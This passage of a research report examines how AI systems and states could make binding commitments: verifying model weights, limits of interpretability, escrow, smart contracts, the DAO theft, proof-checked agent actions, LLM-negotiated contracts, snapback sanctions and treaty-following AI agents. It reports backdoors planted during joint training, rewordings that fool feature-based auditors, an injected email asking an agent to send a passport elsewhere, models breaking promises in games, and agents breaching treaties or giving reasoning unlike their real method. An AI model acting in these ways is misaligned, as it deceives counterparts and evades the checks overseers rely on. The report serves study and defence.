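The systems could jointly build an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of them and have it judge whether each one's promises are sincere. It would not need to punish anyone, so the systems might accept it more easily. However, Leskelä doubts that computing power alone would be enough. No human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, and researchers have struggled for years to emulate a worm with only 302 neurons. The arbitrator would probably have to rely partly on each system's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour. It might also cost more to run than the agreements were worth, unless the systems needed it only for a short time.

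A network of trust would take less effort. If system A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because they have worked together, A and C can make agreements through B. But the systems can use only the links that already happen to exist, and A depends on B's honesty as well as B's judgement of C.

Delegation has a similar weakness. A company can appoint a manager whose only task is to keep it in the market, so that rivals expect him to fight even when fighting is unprofitable. This fails if rivals suspect that the owner will change the manager's instructions, and an AI delegate may be as hard for others to understand as the system that appointed it. Leskelä suggests training a delegate for a single negotiation and letting the other side observe the training. Even then, a more capable system would probably have to carry out the agreement.

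Simple automatic devices avoid most of these problems because outsiders can see how they work, but they can't represent a complicated contract. Repeated dealings can make a commitment credible without a device, because a party that breaks its word loses future business. But they give the least protection when the stakes are high. A party that plans to cheat at that point has good reason to be honest until then, and if it can eliminate the others, it has no future dealings to lose. This is why Patell and Guest doubt that reputation would restrain a dominant state.

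### What to check in a machine enforcer

An arbitrator that also carried out the agreement would need closer inspection. Each party would have to know that the system it inspected is the one running, that the system will act as specified in untested cases, and that no earlier act has undermined it.

The system's identity is the easiest of these to establish. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025) describes a method that uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that even the machine's owner can't easily tamper with. It computes a hash of the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine the model's behaviour, along with the code that runs them. If the hash at deployment matches the hash at inspection, the deployed system is the one that was inspected. Inspectors can also rerun parts of the training to confirm where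 the weights came from. The report estimated that the chip-based method was one to four years away, and it was unclear whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats compliance as a set of separate claims that all need checking. A matching hash supports only one of these claims. Patell and Guest point out that rivals would also have to rule out other powerful systems in secret data centres, which might require intrusive nationwide monitoring of computing hardware.

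Even with the right weights, inspectors can't yet work out everything a model will do. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and finds it still unclear whether current methods can handle the failures that ordinary testing misses, such as deception.

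Researchers often train a simpler network to imitate part of a model, then label the simpler network's "features" according to the inputs that activate them. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) found that a small change of wording can change which features are strongest, even when the meaning stays the same. In one example, the strongest features for a request about growing a pathogen described pathogens, but after the request was reworded, the strongest features described workplace culture. An auditor who relied on the features would have blocked the first request and allowed the second.

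Ladner and Althoff tested this on five small models. When they replaced one word with a synonym, on average roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 strongest features remained in the top 20, depending on the model and the type of imitation network. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, roughly 5 to 14 remained. Some of this instability may come from the models themselves, since a one-word change altered GPT-2's next-word prediction 21% of the time. That would be just as troubling in an enforcer, because it could respond differently to two reports of the same violation.

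They also produced the first formal guarantees for this kind of method, by proving limits on how far an imitation can differ from the original when words are replaced with synonyms. Retraining one imitation network for GPT-2 reduced the proven limit by about 90%, but they could still prove only that two or three of the top 20 features would stay the same. The technique can't yet handle a whole model, only single layers. Inspectors may soon be able to prove which system is running, but they can't prove how a large neural network will apply a treaty to an unforeseen case.

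Joint training would give the parties other evidence, because choosing the data together and watching the whole process would make it harder for one party to bias the result secretly. But one party might still slip in examples that make the system misbehave in response to a signal only that party knows. The parties also have to agree on what counts as a violation. In their discussion of active shields, Patell and Guest warn that each side has an incentive to propose conditions it privately knows how to fake.

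Joint custody would protect the system after training. For example, the parties could encrypt the weights and divide the key among themselves, so that nobody could alter or replace the system alone. This would preserve any flaw already in the system, and any party could block a repair.

Inspecting the enforcer cannot rule out that a party secretly did something elsewhere beforehand. Leskelä notes that an AI system could make itself completely readable after secretly changing something in its environment. A state could hide weapons before the agreement begins, and an enforcer that worked exactly as specified might never find them. Leskelä considers it impossible for parties to disclose everything relevant, since even a tiny difference in what they know could matter. Any agreement therefore carries some risk, and whether the parties should accept it depends on how bad the alternative is, as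 with the rival who could tolerate a 9% chance of destruction.

### Whether the target of a threat can refuse to look

Leskelä argues that this checking favours cooperation. Someone who hopes to gain from a promise has reason to take part in a long inspection, but the target of a threat can refuse. She compares the person making the threat to a kidnapper, who could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract binding him to kill his hostages.

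Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, describe a result by Felix Várdy about a game in which a leader moves first and a follower must pay to see her move. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, the follower already knows what the leader will do, so he doesn't pay. She then has no reason to commit, because he won't see her move, and she loses the advantage of moving first however small the fee. *The Fragility of Commitment* extends this result to many standard models of competition between firms.

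But the same reasoning applies to promises. If country B is certain that A has installed a device that binds it to cooperate, B won't spend effort or money on checking, so A can leave it out. The result assumes more certainty than people usually have. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that a follower is nearly always a little unsure of the leader's move, which makes looking worthwhile. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that the value of commitment returns if players sometimes make mistakes. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds that this value can also survive in a mixed equilibrium if the follower chooses how closely to look.

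A target who refuses to look at the leader's move has to make the refusal believable. In one of Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's examples, the target, who moves second, gets a payoff of 6 if there is at most a two-thirds chance that he can see the leader's move, but only 2 if the chance is at least three quarters. He gets less because she expects him to see her move and takes advantage of that. Looking secretly wouldn't hurt him, and he would be tempted to do it whenever he was unsure what she had done. He may therefore need a commitment device of his own to convince her that he won't look.

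In the territorial game with turns, a retaliation device that B never looks at deters B no better than a secret one, and it could force A into a war it would rather avoid. So if A knows that B won't look, A has good reason not to install the device. But A may have installed it already, and B will refrain from mobilising if it thinks the chance that A has done so is above one quarter. Refusing to look therefore protects B only if B has little reason to suspect a device.

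Leskelä makes an exception for simple mechanisms, which are well suited to destructive threats. The other driver can hardly miss a steering wheel flying out of the window, and needs no expert to explain it. A simple mechanism might still have a hidden off switch, but a threat can succeed despite considerable doubt, as it does against B. The rival who feared destruction, by contrast, needed to be more than 90% sure of American restraint. The recipient of a promise may be more willing to examine the evidence, but may also need much more of it to rely on the promise safely.

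## Escrow, smart contracts and machine-checked contracts

Parties who can't inspect each other closely can put money at risk instead. In escrow, each party gives a stake to a neutral enforcer, who returns it if the party complies and withholds it otherwise. The other side then only has to judge the size of the stake and the enforcer's ability to recognise a breach.

Suppose a party gains *g* by cheating. The enforcer catches a cheat with probability *p* and wrongly punishes an honest party with probability *q*. With a stake of *S*, a party who complies expects to lose *qS*, while one who cheats expects to gain *g* − *pS*. Complying is at least as good when

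(*p* − *q*)*S* ≥ *g*.

If *g* is 10, *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.05, the stake must be at least 10/0.75, or about 13.3. With a perfect enforcer, a stake of 10 would be enough.

A party will join only if its expected wrongful loss, *qS*, is less than its gain from the agreement. With a stake of 13.3, this loss is about 0.67, so a party would join almost any worthwhile agreement. If the enforcer instead catches 30% of cheats but also punishes 20% of honest parties, the stake must be 100 and the expected wrongful loss is 20. A party that would gain 15 from the agreement then stays out, even if it has no wish to cheat. If the enforcer punishes honest parties as often as cheats, no stake is large enough to deter cheating.

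The formula treats *q* as fixed, but if the other side receives forfeited stakes, it has a reason to provoke false penalties. A party who commits first can sometimes force one, as in the earlier escrow for digital goods.

It also assumes that *g* is known. If cheating usually brings 10 but on rare occasions brings 1,000, a stake of 13.3 fails to deter cheating on those occasions, and a stake of 1,333 may be more than anyone can afford to lock up. Sun and colleagues criticize systems that rely on monitoring and penalties on this ground, and cite a case in which someone exploited such an imbalance, causing a $20 million loss. The alternative is a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly, which makes the penalty unnecessary. In 2023, producing such proofs for small neural networks, such as GPT-2, took 10 to 20 times as long as running the networks.

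### Sealing a choice

Cryptographers use the word "commitment" in a narrower sense. A cryptographic commitment fixes a hidden value that its owner can reveal later but can't change. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Computational Extensive-Form Games*, explain it with a game. Player 1 secretly picks one of two options and seals her choice in an envelope. Player 2 then picks an option, and player 1 either opens the envelope or destroys it. She wins if she opens it and the choices differ, and loses otherwise.

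Players who never meet can replace the envelope with a calculation:

1. Player 1 combines her choice with a long random number, using a formula that both players know, and sends player 2 the result.
2. Player 2 announces his own choice.
3. Player 1 sends a key that lets player 2 check which choice she sealed.

The scheme is "hiding" if player 2 can't feasibly work out player 1's choice from the first message. Without the random number, he could try both options and see which one matched. The scheme is "binding" if no key would reveal a different choice. The version Halpern and colleagues use is perfectly binding, but it is hiding only because player 2's computing power is limited.

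Player 1 is committed to what she wrote but not to any action, so she can still refuse to send the key. In this game she gains nothing by refusing, because destroying the envelope counts as a loss. In other settings, refusing to open a commitment can be profitable. Sun and colleagues describe an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are $100 and $60, an auctioneer who can see them can add a fake bid of $99 and collect $39 more. Sealing the bids doesn't prevent this, even though the auctioneer must then submit his fake bids without seeing the others. He can seal fake bids of $70, $80, $90 and $99, wait for the bidders to open theirs, and open only the one he wants.

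A deposit that every bidder forfeits by not opening a bid makes staying silent expensive, which turns the sealed value into a commitment to act. This is an unusually easy case for escrow because anyone can see whether a bid was opened. With *p* near 1 and *q* near 0, the deposit need only be slightly larger than the gain from staying silent.

### How a smart contract holds and releases money

A smart contract replaces the neutral enforcer with a program on a blockchain, a ledger of which many computers keep identical copies. Suppose an insurer and a farmer want a contract that pays the farmer $1,000 if less than 20 millimetres of rain falls in August. It could work as follows:

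1. The insurer sends the program to the network, which stores it and gives it an account of its own.
2. The insurer pays $1,000 into this account and the farmer pays a $50 premium. From then on, money leaves the account only as the program directs.
3. In September a weather service that both sides named in advance sends the program a signed message with the rainfall.
4. The farmer sends a message asking for payment. Every computer runs the program on the same data, reaches the same result and updates its copy of the ledger.

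The program can't look up the rainfall itself. All the computers running it must reach the same result, so they can use only what is already on the ledger or arrives in a message. The program also can't take money from the insurer's bank account or send a bailiff to collect it. Its heaviest penalty is to withhold what the parties have already paid in, so they must lock up the whole stake in advance.

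A supplier of outside data is called an oracle. A signature can prove that the rainfall figure came from the weather service, but the gauge may be 50 kilometres from the farm. The farmer would also gain by paying up to $1,000 for a false report. The parties therefore rely on the oracle instead of a judge, and the oracle may need to put up a stake of its own.

The people who maintain the ledger can also take advantage of its users. The block producer, who decides the order in which the network processes messages, can see pending messages and simulate their effects. If a large order is about to raise the price of an asset from $100 to $103, the block producer can buy just before it and sell just after. Sun and colleagues describe this as a mediator playing strategically. They warn that AI agents that make agreements through such a system may learn similar tricks, such as feeding it false data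 or flooding the network so that rivals' commitments don't arrive, while the program still runs exactly as written.

### The DAO theft and its reversal

The best-known test of whether such programs are irrevocable came in 2016. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. An attacker began to drain it on 17 June and, according to *Posts from June 2016* (2016) on the blog Hacking Distributed, took more than $50 million.

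Ethereum's co-founder Buterin (2016) explained that day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* that the flaw was in a function that let investors split off their share. When the DAO paid out a share, the attacker's program received the money and immediately called the function again. The DAO had not yet recorded the first payment, so it paid the same share again, many times within a single transaction. The code ran as written, but none of the investors had wanted it to allow repeated payments.

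The stolen money had gone into an offshoot of the DAO, and another of the fund's rules gave investors some time by stopping the attacker from withdrawing it for about 27 days. Hacking Distributed (2016) reported that friendly hackers used the same flaw to move the remaining funds out of reach. Buterin described a proposed software change that would freeze the stolen money by making the network reject any transaction that took money out of the DAO or its offshoots. But researchers writing on Hacking Distributed found that attackers could use this change to clog the network.

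That left a more drastic option, a hard fork, in which the people who run the network switch to software that edits the ledger. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote for the Ethereum Foundation that "no decision is the right one" and that the foundation could not make it alone, so it asked the community. On 20 July the new software moved about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, from the attacker's and the friendly hackers' accounts into a contract that repaid investors. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, put support at roughly 85% of miners, the operators who add new entries to the ledger. The fork changed who owned the ether but left every rule for running contracts unchanged, according to the formal record, *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017).

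A minority rejected the fork and kept the old ledger running under the name Ethereum Classic. Fortune (2016) reported that they believed "code is law", so even reversing a crime would undermine the purpose of a blockchain, and that they complained that some of the fork's supporters had conflicts of interest. In a published declaration of independence, they accused the other side of violating the ledger's immutability. Six days after the fork, Buterin (2016) announced in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that the foundation would put its resources into the new version.

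The contract bound the attacker and the investors, but not the people who ran the network. Any smart contract is irrevocable only as long as the people running its network don't override it. They are unlikely to split a network over a $100 contract, so a small agreement may bind its parties more firmly than a very large one. The DAO is weaker evidence about what happens when parties simply regret a contract, because the community was undoing a theft made possible by a mistake. It might have been much less willing to release parties from a contract that worked as everyone had intended.

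On the day of the theft, Buterin advised keeping contracts below about $10 million until programmers had better tools for finding such flaws. He made an exception for assets whose value already depends on the community's agreement, since the community could easily correct those.

### A proof before every action

The DAO's programmers wrote rules for when to pay but missed a case in which the rules allowed too large a payment. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes that the parties instead write down conditions that must stay true, and that an AI agent must prove before each action that they will.

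In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which may favour the agency's partners. The formal contract contains three clauses that must hold at every moment:

- The agent commits at most €2,000, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, from an AI model and prompt that both sides chose when they signed.

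The contract also has a goal, which is met when all three nights are booked and the visa is granted. The agency then receives €300 from escrow without needing the family's approval. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass first, the family gets the €300 back.

The agent runs inside the "Airlock", a program that holds the escrow and the passport and is the agent's only means of acting on the outside world. To book a hotel, the agent submits the request with a proof. The Airlock itself determines what the proof must show. For every state *s* that satisfies the contract's clauses and is consistent with what the agent can see, the proof must show that at least one state *s*′ could arise from *s* during the action, and that every such *s*′ also satisfies the clauses. If no *s*′ were required, an action that the contract's description of the booking tool didn't cover would pass automatically.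 A small proof checker then tests the proof. If it is valid, the Airlock makes the booking. Otherwise, the Airlock returns an error message.

Checking a proof is easy, even though finding one may be hard, so the untrusted agent has to find it. If the agent has committed €900 of a €2,000 budget, it can prove that a booking capped at €1,100 respects the budget. It can't prove this for a cap of €1,101, because the statement is false.

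In a sample session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the request because the hotel has no rating. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, asks again and gets the same recorded answer, and then books a different hotel rated 8. Later the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a strange address, and the Airlock rejects that too. The Airlock doesn't have to recognise the conflict of interest or the malicious email. No one has to prove how the agent will behave in general either, which was the difficulty with FairBot when the other player is a large neural network.

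Ciliberto and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the clauses hold at every instant of the contract, even if the agent is hostile. They also proved that payment can begin only if the goal has been met, and that if the contract has a deadline, either payment or termination begins by then. They wrote the definitions and proofs in Lean.

None of the assumptions concerns the agent's intentions, but they leave plenty for the parties to trust:

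- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and the Airlock runs as written. Anyone may host it, because a secure chip can attest to the software it is running, but the parties then depend on the chip.
- The agent has no other way to act on anything the contract protects.
- The descriptions of the tools cover everything that can happen. If a hotel can charge a fee that the description leaves out, the family may pay more than €2,000 even though every proof was valid.
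- The records match the world. A record that the hotel confirmed a booking stays true after the hotel cancels, but a record that the room is still reserved does not.
- The clauses express what the parties want. A contract could require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match, and the agent could then satisfy every clause with a useless trip.

For the last problem, Ciliberto and colleagues suggest an AI assistant that searches for odd outcomes the clauses would allow and shows them to the parties before they sign. For failures by a hotel or payment service, they suggest deposits or insurance. The escrow inequality applies to these too, including the need for someone to establish that a failure occurred.

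The Airlock can block an action, but it can't make the agent act. If the agent gives up, the family gets its €300 back but has no holiday. The method therefore suits promises not to do something, and payment for finished work, better than promises to come to someone's aid. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough, or whether people can write clauses that capture what they mean. Language models have become good at formal proofs, so writing the clauses may be the greater obstacle.

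### Committing to forget

The Airlock hides the passport's contents from the agent, which doesn't need them. In other deals, a party has to see the information before it can agree. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer can't judge information without seeing it, and after seeing it has no reason to pay. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) proposes that the buyer's AI agent commit to forgetting, which a human buyer could not do. The agent would examine the information inside a trusted execution environment, the protected part of a chip described earlier. If the agent declined to buy, the hardware would delete what the agent had seen.

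A seller can also gain by forgetting a customer, because forgetting has the same effect as a promise not to raise the price. Suppose a customer visits a shop on two days and values the product at the same amount each day, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the shop remembers him, its best plan is to charge 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 on the second if he bought and 0.3 if he didn't. He foresees the higher price, so he buys on the first day only if he values the product at 0.6 or more. With probability 0.4 he buys on both days, and the shop earns 0.9. With probability 0.3 he buys only on the second day, and the shop earns 0.3. Its average over the two days is 0.45. If the shop visibly forgets him overnight, it charges 0.5 on both days, he has no reason to hold back, and its average rises to 0.5.

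Schlegel and Sun also apply the idea to war. In the earlier dispute, a strong country B could keep the peace by proving its strength, but the proof might help A defeat B. If A's inspector could examine B's forces, negotiate, and then forget the details, B could safely let the inspector in. A human general can't do this, but an AI inspector might, if B trusted the hardware and A trusted the inspector's judgement without seeing its evidence.

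The same power can make a bargainer less likely to concede. A rug seller asks $10,000, and a buyer offers $4,000. Each hopes the other will give in first. If the buyer visibly makes himself unable to remember how long he has been waiting, he will behave the same way at every moment, so the seller has no reason to expect him to give in eventually. In the equilibrium Schlegel and Sun construct, the seller accepts $4,000.

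All of this depends on nobody having a second copy. Researchers have extracted secrets from protected hardware by observing its timing and memory access patterns, and a buyer who can do this gets the information without paying.

### Contracts that language models negotiate

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate their own contracts instead of having people write them. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a board of 16 squares from one corner to the other. To enter a coloured square, a player must give up a chip of that colour. Each player starts with two green chips, and the rest of their chips are all one colour. A player who reaches the opposite corner scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip left, and one who doesn't scores nothing.

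The players can promise to pay for each other's later moves. Red might pay for Blue's step now in return for help three turns later, but nothing forces Blue to help. When six models each played against a copy of themselves, they broke an average of 32% of these promises, some deliberately and some because they had run out of chips. Haiku 4.5 broke 1% and the small model Qwen-3-30B broke 94%.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move, in one of three forms:

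- In a coded trading contract, a list specifies who pays for which square. The game makes each payment automatically, and a player who can't pay scores zero.
- In a natural-language trading contract, the players' conversation is itself the contract. Another language model rereads it at each move and decides whether it covers the move.
- In a coded points contract, each player can promise that, on reaching the goal, they will give the other up to 20 of their own points.

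Coded trading contracts raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both finished in 79% of games with a coded contract, 61% with no contract, and 46% with a natural-language contract.

Wyse and colleagues found that the judge interpreted the conversations very accurately, so it was not the main cause. The two kinds of trading contract also covered about the same number of squares, roughly 1.3 for each player. Each player needed two chips from the other, so they usually still had to trade during the game. But players with natural-language contracts seem to have treated these incomplete agreements as complete. They proposed 1.4 further deals per game and accepted 0.7, compared with 3.0 and 1.4 under coded contracts. When they turned down a trade, they gave the existing contract as the reason 94% of the time, compared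 with 74% under coded contracts.

The weaker models lacked more than enforcement, since LLaMA Maverick reached 97% of the maximum score without any contract, even though it broke 13% of its promises. The six models were well behind the best available in July 2026, and stronger models might detect the gaps in a natural-language agreement. Five of the six played each board only once under each type of contract.

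On some boards, Red could finish alone while Blue needed help. Coded trading contracts raised Blue's average score on these boards by 68% and did not significantly change Red's. Red could have demanded more for its help, but the models often agreed on an equal number of squares for each side. Points contracts, which the game enforced just as strictly, were much less even. On 39% of these boards, only one player was promised any points for the other's success.

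## Treaties carried out by machines

In the experiments with language models, the game made every payment that a coded contract required. States have no authority above them that could do the same. *Smart treaties* (Lehmann, 2025) starts from the usual conclusion that treaties must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must gain more by keeping the treaty than by breaking it for as long as the treaty lasts.

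Suppose two states play the Prisoner's Dilemma every year with the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and one breach ends their cooperation for good. A state that breaks the treaty gets 5 instead of 3 this year, but 1 instead of 3 in every later year. If it values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, its later losses are worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*) today. These losses outweigh the gain of 2 if *d* is more than one half, as it is for any government that looks a few years ahead. But if a surprise breach would bring a gain of 20, *d* must be more than about 0.91 for the losses to outweigh it.

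Carrying out an agreement can make it less stable. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi imagines two countries that agree the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war between them. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60% of the disputed resources. But those resources would make it stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more.

### Automatic sanctions on Iran

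The mildest way to automate enforcement is to change what happens when people fail to act. In 2015 Iran made a nuclear deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. Iran agreed to cut its centrifuges by two thirds and give up 98% of its enriched uranium, and in return the UN Security Council would lift its sanctions on Iran. The Council endorsed the deal unanimously, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

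The Western powers wanted a credible threat to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal. Normally, new sanctions need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia or China could have protected Iran. A promise not to veto would have had the usual weakness that they might later gain by breaking it.

The solution, known as "snapback", was to reverse the question on which the Council votes:

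1. A party to the deal notifies the Council that another party has seriously failed to keep its commitments.
2. Within 30 days, the Council votes on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted.
3. If the Council does not adopt the resolution, the old sanctions apply again.

A veto at the second step brings the sanctions back, so the United States, Britain or France could restore them alone, and Russia and China could not prevent it. By voting for the procedure, Russia and China gave up an option they might later want, as a commitment device requires.

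However, a complaint triggered snapback, and nobody had to prove the complaint was true. Under the escrow inequality, a penalty deters cheating only if it falls on cheats more often than on honest parties. Snapback made punishment very likely once a Western power complained, but did little to protect Iran from a false complaint.

It also gave Iran no equivalent penalty to impose. When the United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, Iran could respond only by suspending its own commitments, which it began to do a year later. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback anyway, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant. Most other Council members denied that it could still start the automatic process, and in practice the UN sanctions stayed lifted.

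France, Germany and Britain had not left the deal, and their attempt in 2025 succeeded. The sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). They freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles.

Russia had already argued against this result. In *Letter dated 11 August 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i*, the Russian diplomat Polyanskiy (2025) argued that the three countries had broken their own promises to lift sanctions and so could not enforce Iran's promises. He also argued that they had skipped the deal's dispute procedure, under which a complaint was supposed to go first to a commission of all the parties, and then to their foreign ministers or a three-member advisory board.

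According to Polyanskiy, nobody could complete this procedure, because it set time limits without specifying when they began, which days counted or how a case moved from one stage to the next. He thought the parties had to fill these gaps by consensus. If he was right, Iran could have blocked every complaint by withholding its consent, and reversing the veto would have achieved nothing. The three European governments acted on the opposite reading.

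The dispute continued after the sanctions returned. Snapback had authorised a panel of experts to monitor them, and the UN Secretary-General proposed members, but they never won approval. In September 2026, Massoud's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reported that Russia and China also opposed reviving the committee that would oversee the sanctions. A week later they vetoed an American proposal to extend the panel's mandate, although 11 members voted for it. Russia maintained that the 2015 resolution had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council had finished with the matter, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

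The legal mechanism worked in 2025 because inaction was enough to bring the sanctions back. Russia and China could not veto their return, but they could obstruct enforcement, which required people to appoint experts, freeze accounts and stop shipments. The sanctions still hurt Iran wherever governments apply them.

Snapback is also hard to reverse. Polyanskiy warned that the resolution has no provision for lifting the restored sanctions a second time. Lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

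### Smart treaties

If each party pays a penalty in advance, governments don't have to cooperate later to collect it. Assadi cites a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries deposit large sums when they sign an environmental treaty and lose the money if they violate it. Assadi suggests that peace treaties could use the same method.

States have occasionally put money in escrow. Iran deposited the equivalent of $3.95 billion in 2024 money under the Algiers Accords, its 1981 settlement with the United States. In 2003 Libya placed the equivalent of $4.6 billion with a Swiss bank so that other states would lift sanctions over the bombing of Pan Am flight 103. Lehmann, who gives both figures, asks why states have not used escrow more often.

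In 2020 the political scientist Bernhard Reinsberg proposed putting such agreements on a blockchain. Lehmann calls the result a "smart treaty", an agreement between states in the form of a smart contract. Reinsberg argued that it would impose penalties automatically and impartially where no court could collect them. States could then make agreements that would otherwise be worthless.

Lehmann tests this with two imaginary countries on the brink of war, Nation A and Nation B. Each fears that the other will strike first. They sign a non-aggression treaty that requires an attacker to pay its victim, and a smart contract is supposed to transfer the money.

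Suppose A reports an attack and B denies it. As with the rainfall contract, the program has no way to check, so someone has to supply the answer. Reinsberg suggested two ways to do this without a human judge.

One was a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happened. A price close to $1 means traders think B probably attacked. But an ordinary prediction market also needs a trusted person to establish what happened before the contracts can pay out. A "self-resolving" market avoids this by treating the final price as the truth. Lehmann compares this to a bubble, because the contracts have no value apart from what traders expect other traders to pay. If a $4 billion penalty depended on the price, a government could afford to lose hundreds of millions of dollars manipulating it.

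Reinsberg also suggested connecting sensors to the blockchain. Lehmann accepts that this is technically possible, but objects that a faulty sensor could trigger a mistaken transfer of billions of dollars and that whoever maintained the sensors would have the power to decide the case. He concludes that the treaty needs an arbiter whom both sides trust, and if that arbiter is a person or an organisation, enforcement is no longer automatic.

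The countries must also deposit the whole penalty in advance, in cryptocurrency. Suppose a surprise attack would be worth $4 billion to A, which has deposited $5 billion. If the currency loses 30% of its value, A's deposit is worth $3.5 billion, and attacking becomes profitable. To deter A even if the currency lost half its value, the deposit would have to be more than $8 billion. An ordinary escrow account in dollars would need a much smaller margin.

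Obtaining this much cryptocurrency could be difficult. A country could mine it, using computers to help maintain the ledger in return for new coins. In 2024, Bitcoin miners worldwide earned a total of about $30 million a day. With a tenth of their computing power, a country would need about three and a half years to collect $4 billion. With more than half, it could rewrite recent transactions, which would destroy confidence in the currency. Buying the coins would be faster. The car company Tesla once bought $1.5 billion of Bitcoin in one quarter. However the country obtains the coins, the deposit deters only if the country expects to be able to sell them for ordinary money.

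A private key, a secret number that nobody can reset, controls each account. If B loses its key, it can't collect compensation. If the arbiter loses its key, nobody can report a violation and the treaty stops working. Anyone who stole the arbiter's key could send the money to either side. An army that conquered B might also capture B's key and take the penalty back.

Lehmann concludes that a smart treaty is an escrow account with extra risks. Its main advantage is keeping the money outside any country's jurisdiction, whereas a bank must obey the government where it operates. Even this advantage depends on the people who run the network, who took back the stolen money after the DAO theft. Reinsberg himself accepted that a blockchain is no better than ordinary international law when something has to happen in the physical world. For example, a smart treaty could make A pay for an invasion but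 could not physically stop it.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments use AI agents that follow their orders unless an order would breach a particular treaty. An agent that helps to drive tanks, for example, could refuse to do so if it would breach the treaty. Because such an agent would prevent a breach instead of imposing a penalty afterwards, the parties would not have to deposit a stake.

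The proposal addresses a problem that ordinary AI agents may create. An agent loyal to its government but indifferent to law could break a treaty whenever this seemed useful, even without an order. Other governments could not tell whether anyone had ordered the breach, and might assume that someone had. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, leak them to the press or worry about prosecution. Loyal AI agents would have fewer reasons to hold back, so even an honest government would find it harder to convince others that it would keep its word.

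*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that an agent could check each plan in a written chain of reasoning before it acts:

1. The agent looks for ways in which its goal, or the steps towards it, might breach the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provisions and considers how to interpret them.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other applicable law or the rulings of a body that the treaty names.
4. It estimates the chance that the action would be a breach.
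5. If this chance is above an agreed limit, it refuses and looks for another way to achieve the goal. Otherwise it may go ahead.

The limit in the last step matters more for a machine than for a human adviser because the machine makes many more decisions. If a machine takes 1,000 doubtful actions in a year, each with a 2% chance of being a breach, it will commit 20 breaches on average.

#### Who interprets the treaty

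By default, the agents would follow the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, whose rules also bind states that haven't joined it, as customary law. An interpreter must read the words in their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter must also consider any later agreements between the parties and how the parties have applied the treaty.

Government lawyers commonly interpret a treaty in a defensible way that favours their side, rather than as a neutral judge would. Governments may want their agents to do the same. Both sides' agents could then follow the treaty faithfully but act on different interpretations of it. This might be tolerable for a minor trade rule, but not for a limit on cyberattacks.

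The parties could also corrupt the evidence. If an agent learns from public records how states apply a treaty, a government could flood the internet with false records. *Treaty-Following AI* points to the Pravda network, a group of websites that has published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, apparently to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories at least a third of the time. Agents could avoid some false records by using only an authenticated archive.

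Alternatively, the treaty could define its own terms and create a tribunal of human judges to settle doubtful cases. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases to give the agents precedents before a real dispute arose. The judges would make the final decisions and could adapt the treaty to new circumstances. But if their rulings moved too far from what the governments wanted, some might withdraw.

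Evidence about the agents' legal ability is mixed. Judges in a 2025 international moot court competition gave anonymous AI-written submissions average to superior marks, but found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. In experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, language models correctly described how to identify customary international law but used a different method to reach their own answers. An agent's written reasoning may therefore not show why it approved an action. The parties could instead test the agents on many cases and accept them if their answers were consistently right, which is how people often assess human judges.

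#### Loopholes and responsibility

An agent skilled in legal reasoning might conclude that the treaty doesn't bind it because it is neither a state nor an official of one. Private companies, for example, have no direct duties under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only under the national laws that implement it. A treaty can close this gap by naming the agents it covers.

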